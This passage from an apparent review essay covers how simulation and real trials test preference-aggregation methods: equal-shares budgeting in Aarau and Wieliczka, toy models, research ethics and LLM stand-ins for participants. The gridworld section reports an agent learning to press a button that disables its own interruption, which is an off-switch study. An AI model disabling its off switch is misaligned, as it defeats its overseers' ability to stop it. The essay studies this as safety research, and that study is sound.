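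Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies work because they have ways of resolving conflicts between people who will go on disagreeing. They reject the idea that a society has a deep shared objective that better information would reveal, and they criticise alignment because trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on the rest. Voting can be one way of resolving conflicts, and a vote then succeeds if the losing side accepts the result and takes part again. Simulated agents can't show whether this would happen, because they have no real result to accept.

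### From past ballots to a city budget

A claim that a method will work for real people is stronger if it holds up in a series of tests, each less artificial than the last. Researchers can first run the method under several population models, including some with opposing camps, and drop any conclusion that holds in only one of them. Next they can apply it to human ballots or answers that weren't used to design it. This tests the method on real preferences, but it can't show how people would change their votes under a new rule. An experiment with real payments can show this. A field trial adds options that people care about and an institution that has to carry out the result. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign several towns to different rules, survey the losers separately, and return after a few elections.

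The method of equal shares, the proportional budgeting rule from the comparison of personas and voters in Aarau, has gone further along this path than any other method described so far. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, built a public library of past votes on local projects and recalculated the winners. Their results suggest that equal shares would have been considerably fairer than the usual greedy rule. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recalculated the winners of 35 votes in that city and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness studied, with slightly lower total voter satisfaction.

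Equal shares could also cause resentment by rejecting popular projects. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) applied the method to 811 past votes and found that it can reject even projects among the four most popular if their supporters' shares of the budget cannot cover the cost.

A laboratory experiment on ballot formats and ways of explaining the result came between the recalculations and the Swiss field trial. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), the experiment's preliminary findings led Aarau to let residents distribute ten points among projects and to count the points with equal shares. The city's website also used explanations modelled on those in the experiment.

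The Polish town of Wieliczka had used the method earlier, in April 2023, to divide a million złoty among environmental projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), an analysis by a team that includes developers of the method, reports that 18% of the 6,586 voters got none of the projects they chose. The greedy rule would have left 28% with none if people had cast the same ballots.

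The vote also exposed a problem with short ballots. About half the voters chose only one project, and the published percentages imply that roughly 27% of them got nothing, compared with 9% of those who chose more. When Świecie, another Polish municipality, used the method later that year, it required at least three choices. *Świecie 2023* attributes this partly to Wieliczka's experience. But a voter who adds two projects only to complete her ballot may end up helping to pay for them.

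Wieliczka's organisers also had to explain why some well-supported projects lost. One educational path cost 100,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 93,900 left because 40,000 of their money had gone to a more popular green area that many of them had also voted for. The explanation is clear, but it also shows people how to vote strategically. Someone who is sure the green area will win can leave it off her next ballot and save her share for the path. Recalculating old ballots cannot show how many people will learn to do this, and neither can the first election under a new rule.

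Aarau's trial, also in 2023, collected more evidence about voters' opinions. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that residents proposed 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot, and that 1,703 people voted. Equal shares funded 17 projects, where the greedy rule would have funded 7. Five districts got more projects than under the greedy rule, and none got fewer. A third of the voters supported "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, but it would have taken 40% of the budget and was not funded. In surveys both before and after the vote, residents preferred equal shares and considered it fairer.

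One of the trial's measures, the share of a voter's chosen projects that win, favours any rule that funds many cheap projects. If 17 of the 33 projects win, a voter who chose at random would expect 52% of her choices to win, compared with 21% if 7 win. The geographical results and the surveys are better evidence.

The proposals were also unusually cheap. The average one would have used 14% of the budget, about half the typical share in 345 earlier votes elsewhere. Pournaras and colleagues attribute this to the voting rule, which makes expensive projects harder to fund. If so, recalculating past votes under this rule misses part of its effect, because the old proposals were written for a different rule. But Aarau is one city with one budget, and the comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of other differences between Aarau and the earlier votes.

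The stakes were also low. Aarau's budget was 50,000 Swiss francs for about 22,000 residents, or a little over two francs each, and fewer than 8% of residents voted. Pournaras and colleagues helped design the process they evaluated. A comparison of several cities with larger budgets, done by independent researchers, would be a stronger test.

Other places have since adopted the method. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) lists Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland as well as Świecie. In a 2025 cultural funding programme, 38 residents divided 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposals, using a version that combines voting with discussion. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) explains that the spending power was split between individuals and groups, with the groups assessing the proposals' effects in particular fields. Each funded project came with a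 receipt showing how much support it received from each source.

These trials decided which local projects to fund, not how an AI system should behave. The methods designed for AI have had less real-world testing. Koster and colleagues tested their learned mechanisms on paid players, and Tessler and colleagues tried the Habermas Machine in a virtual citizens' assembly, but neither study gave participants control over a public decision. Freedman's juries and Alamdari and colleagues' policy rules have so far been tested only on simulated people.

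## The case for simulation as basic research

Many researchers who build toy societies defend the work as basic research, which aims at understanding and needs no immediate use. They do not recommend their methods for real societies. They argue that simulating a vague proposal means making it precise enough to test, which exposes faults before the proposal affects real people. Simulation also permits experiments that would be unethical or impossible in a real society, and it can give researchers shared test cases.

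### Proposals precise enough to fail

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function, which is preference aggregation within one person. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he says he built a toy model to illustrate this research agenda, find out where it works and where it fails, let other people criticise it usefully, and so improve it.

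Armstrong represents a person with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. A conveyor belt carries objects to the right and eventually out of the room, and the robot dislikes every step. But its preferences don't compare a blue egg on the belt with one on the floor. When the robot never compares two groups of outcomes, Armstrong's procedure gives both groups the same average value. Suppose the belt has four positions, each step lowers an egg's value by 1, and both averages are zero. The positions are then worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so an egg at the start of the belt is worth more than an egg lying safely on the floor.

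Armstrong points out that common sense would never make these values positive. A later step removes them, but only because he also gave the robot a preference that only the bins should matter. Working through the example made him suspect that there is a cleaner way to combine preferences. One reader offered the kind of criticism he wanted, commenting that people make systematic mistakes in surveys without noticing and that a model built on their answers would miss this. The reader's example was failing to use a consistent scale for values of very different sizes.

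The exercise tests only the parts Armstrong wrote out. He assumes that a machine-learning system would recognise unimportant differences between the robot's answers as noise. He would have preferred to use a real learning agent, but could not find one that was transparent enough.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) did something similar for the safety of learning systems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They turned eight problems into small grid puzzles, each with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. One problem is how to make an agent reach its goal without causing irreversible side effects. In the grid version, a box blocks the direct path. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. Pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, subtracts 10 from the hidden score only.

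In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, the short route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. A detour of two more steps leaves the box movable and earns 43 on both. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the puzzle, and both learned to ignore what happened to the box. Researchers who propose a general method for avoiding side effects can test it on this puzzle by seeing which route it takes.

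### Faults found early

Leike and colleagues describe their worlds as "minimal safety checks". They argue that an algorithm that misbehaves in a grid of at most a hundred squares is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated environment where testing is much harder.

In the off-switch world, an agent crossing a warehouse has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which stops it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by stepping on a button, which adds four steps to its route. The direct route earns 42 if the agent isn't interrupted, and the route by the button earns 38. But an interrupted agent loses a point at every step until the episode ends at step 100, so the direct route averages about −29. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore disable its own off switch.

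One of the two algorithms, A2C, did that. The other, Rainbow, was indifferent to interruptions, as theory had predicted, but only after the researchers changed the code so that it learned from the action it took rather than the one it proposed. It is safer to discover such a detail in a simulation than in a warehouse where people work.

When a method fails in a toy world, researchers still have to work out why. Both algorithms explore by moving at random, which works poorly in a grid, and Leike and colleagues had to tune them a good deal before they could collect even the visible reward. A method can also fail because it lacks information in the toy world that it would have in practice. The utilitarian rule did badly in Alamdari and colleagues' warehouses partly because it received penalties on arbitrary scales, and a designer who could find out how much each incident hurt people might get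 better results with it.

### Experiments that nobody could run

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with language models, three of them commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight lower costs, and eight more diverse data. Six argued that simulation protects people from harm. One of these suggested experiments on what to say to a suicidal person, as an example of research that would be "unethical to run on human subjects".

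The same argument applies to experiments on whole groups. Zhang and colleagues let a simulated community run short of resources to see how its survival depended on its members' values. Doing this to a real community would harm people. Other experiments would harm no one but are impractical to run with people. Koster and colleagues say that training their payment mechanism on live players would have been "prohibitively costly and time-consuming".

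However, when an experiment is too dangerous to run on people, researchers can't run it to check the simulation either. If a simulated person responds well to a sentence, that may suggest what to look for in records of real conversations with people in crisis, but it would be reckless to give a counsellor the sentence on that evidence alone. Protecting people is therefore a good reason to use simulations for generating hypotheses, but a much weaker reason to use them for settling those hypotheses.

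### Shared test cases

Machine learning has often advanced faster once researchers had a common dataset, and Leike and colleagues wanted their suite to speed up safety research in the same way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* still uses five of its toy problems and adds five written versions set in realistic tasks, such as migrating a database or reviewing a deployment.

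A shared test can lose its value if people design for it. Leike and colleagues warn that using the hidden score to train an agent would not be progress, and that although a test suite can reveal a problem, passing it never proves there is none. Tests also change as researchers reuse them. In the original off-switch world, the hidden score counts only the episodes without an interruption, whereas the 2026 paper treats the reward and the hidden score as identical and judges safety by whether the agent avoids the button. The two papers' results are therefore not directly comparable, even though the puzzle has the same name.

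The 2017 suite offers little help with preference aggregation, because Leike and colleagues left out multi-agent and reward-learning problems, which they found harder to express as grids. Aggregation researchers have tended to build their own worlds. Alamdari and colleagues tested max-quantile on warehouses, and Ecoffet and Lehman tested variance voting on trolley problems, so we can't tell from their experiments which rule is better at anything. Simulation has mostly yet to provide common tests for comparing rules, but a shared suite could start with small cases that each isolate a known fault, such as an election with a near-copy of one option, a thermostat whose users exaggerate, and a minority with much more at stake than the majority.

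### What research ethics rules require

Conference rules for simulations depend on whether real people take part. When researchers or a technical system interact directly with human participants, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to go through their institution's review process, or an informal equivalent if no formal one exists. It also requires fair pay for participants. A simulated election using random rankings needs no such review, but Koster and colleagues' games did. The committee that approved them belongs to DeepMind, though outside academics staff and chair it.

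A language-model persona invented from census categories involves no human participant, but a digital twin needs a real person's interview or survey answers. Under the NeurIPS code, authors who create a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. They should also minimise identifying information, which is hard to do while making a twin as detailed as possible.

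Calling a paper basic research changes how reviewers assess it. Authors choose a contribution type, such as "Theory" or "Concept & Feasibility", which covers risky ideas with preliminary results. Reviewers then judge the paper as that type, so a proof doesn't need a field trial. Whatever the type, authors must consider possible negative effects on society, though they don't need a section called "broader impacts", and they must follow the code of ethics. Under the code, for instance, they should say whether their approach could be used to impersonate public figures and influence political processes.

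The label also does not justify overclaiming. The code requires concrete evidence for any claim of "diverse or universal representation", so a researcher who presents a thousand personas as a cross-section of a country must justify that description. Under the NeurIPS checklist attached to every paper, the abstract and introduction should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. Authors may mention larger goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not achieve them. The checklist also instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, so authors have less reason to hide them.

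### Whether simulated participants displace real ones

Agnew and colleagues accept that language models could save money, and that this would most help researchers outside the large companies. One proposal they reviewed estimates that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on an online platform. At that price, the money for 100 human answers buys 3,000 simulated ones, and a researcher with a deadline may stop recruiting people altogether.

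Agnew and colleagues raise two kinds of objection. The first concerns the limits of current models, which produce false statements, give opinions that don't change after training, and represent some groups poorly. They concede that these problems don't undermine the argument that simulation protects participants, and that better models might solve them.

Their other objections would apply even to a perfect simulation. They use "representation" to mean responding to people's interests as those interests change, and "inclusion" to mean giving people some power over the work. A participant can withhold her data, complain, drop out, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. A persona of her does none of this, so power passes from the participant to the developer. Agnew and colleagues find it ironic that some proposals would simulate marginalised groups to correct their exclusion.

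Replacing people with models also affects what a researcher can learn. When a user compares two website designs on a scale from 1 to 7 and answers 2, meaning they prefer the first, the researcher understands the answer partly by imagining herself in the user's place. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into the laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a 2. The alien may prefer the first design, but the researcher has no good reason to think so. Models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues think a researcher's ability to imagine herself in a model's place is still very limited.

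These objections are strongest when a simulation replaces people the researcher could have asked, as in Yan and colleagues' transit votes. They barely apply to an election among random rankings, which replaces nobody, or to a gridworld, where the researcher wrote the reward functions and knows exactly what each number means. Agnew and colleagues' review also excludes studies of how language-model agents behave in their own right, so its argument does not cover work like De Marzo and colleagues' conformity experiments.

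*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) takes the middle position that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them. Agnew and colleagues also leave some room for substitution, if the people concerned help to set the agenda, keep checking whether their substitutes represent them, and have a way to object. They add that people might prefer to hand over the job, but that somebody should ask them first. Asking them seems a reasonable condition for any simulation that claims to represent a particular community, though it would be excessive for a paper about Borda count.

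### Policy claims, manipulation and urgency

Toy results can also end up as evidence for policies. Koster and colleagues try to prevent this. They write that their results do not support "AI government", and that their method is a way of doing research, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". They would let AI help to develop policies and leave the decision to carry them out with elected representatives. (Even this division gives the system some influence, because representatives can adopt only the proposals that reach them.)

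But the abstract of the same preprint suggests that the methods "may be useful for designing social and economic policies", and the results section compares the inequality in one version of the four-player game to that of present-day Russia. A minister's adviser is more likely to read the abstract than the last paragraph of the discussion, so the disclaimer, though sincere, would do more good in the abstract.

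A second worry is manipulation. Koster and colleagues' system searched for a mechanism that would win simulated votes. A political campaign could use the same approach to search for wording that makes an unpopular policy sound attractive, testing thousands of messages on personas before any voter saw one. Simulations could help with this even if they get the size of effects wrong. Park and colleagues' simulated people greatly exaggerated the effects of experiments, but they were good at predicting which effects would be larger, which is enough for a campaign that only wants to know which message works best.

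The danger that simulations will be used for manipulation depends on the kind of simulation. A campaign can learn nothing about its voters from random rankings and very little from a gridworld, but it could learn a lot from personas built from long interviews. As simulated people become more faithful, they become more useful for both research and manipulation, and "basic research" becomes a weaker defence for releasing them without restrictions. NeurIPS asks researchers to provide safeguards, such as conditions of use, when they release models with a high risk of misuse.

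The last objection is that deployed systems need solutions now. Freedman notes that AI already helps to moderate online communities and informs decisions about organ exchange and food donation, where people's interests conflict. But some basic results are useful immediately. An engineer can use the proofs about reward models to see which voting rule her training procedure resembles, without simulating any citizens. Other results become useful later. In 2017 Leike and colleagues chose their problems with very powerful future systems in mind and said the problems might matter less until such systems existed. By 2026 other researchers were testing the same problems in routine software tasks.

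Urgency does not make an untested simulation more reliable, though. A developer who needs an answer this month would usually do better to survey a few hundred real users than to wait for theory or trust a thousand simulated personas.

### When the label stops fitting

As a practical test, simulation work is no longer only basic research if different simulated people would have changed what a user received.

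Freedman's published experiment passes this test. Imaginary jurors from three centuries voted on a fixed list of answers, and no user saw the winning answers. But Freedman designed the method for real systems and presents it as practical to deploy. If a developer put such a jury into a chatbot, the jury's votes would decide what people read about marriage or women's rights. In the paper's ethical statement, Freedman warns that if developers choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule without enough transparency or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes". The same concern applies to simulation-augmented generation, where a system consults simulated people before it replies.

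Simulated votes can also influence a chatbot's answers indirectly. If developers use the votes only to select training examples, the jury isn't running when the chatbot answers, but a different simulated population would still have produced different answers. A small trial also counts, because testing the jury on 1% of a service's ten million users would affect 100,000 people.

From that point, researchers need evidence from humans in the population they claim to represent, and people need a way to challenge the result. Conference rules will not guarantee either, because they apply only to submitted work and not to a company that adds a simulated jury to its product without publishing anything.

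### What a paper should disclose

Good reporting can settle much of this, and Freedman's paper is a useful model. It prints the weights for every camp in every century and says they were chosen by hand. It names the language model that wrote the answers, includes the prompts and releases the code. Readers can see, for example, that the prompt banned the names of the six moral dimensions, which made it harder for the raters to score an answer by its vocabulary. The main results vary the jurors and the voting rule but all use the same average weights, so a reader who doubts those weights would have to rerun the code.

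| Subject | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Population model | How the researchers generated the preferences, which numbers they chose by hand, and whom they left out |
| Models and prompts | The exact version and settings of each language model, the full prompts, and whether a model judged its own output |
| Sensitivity checks | What happened with other populations, models, wordings, option orders and group sizes, including any change that reversed the result |
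| Human data | Whose answers the simulation used, whether they consented, and which human answers the researchers held back for testing |
| Intended reach | Which people, decisions and conditions the claim covers, and whether the method is ready for use |

A company can withdraw a model at any time, so others may be unable to repeat an experiment that used it a year later, even with the right prompts. Researchers should therefore also publish the model's raw replies.

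An abstract should state how far its result is meant to apply, specifically enough that the claim could be shown to be wrong. For the warehouse experiment, a suitable claim would be that max-quantile gave truthful agents more equal returns than five other rules did, in randomly generated worlds with five warehouses and arbitrary reward scales. The shorter claim "max-quantile is fairer" would omit the conditions that a city or a chatbot developer most needs to check.
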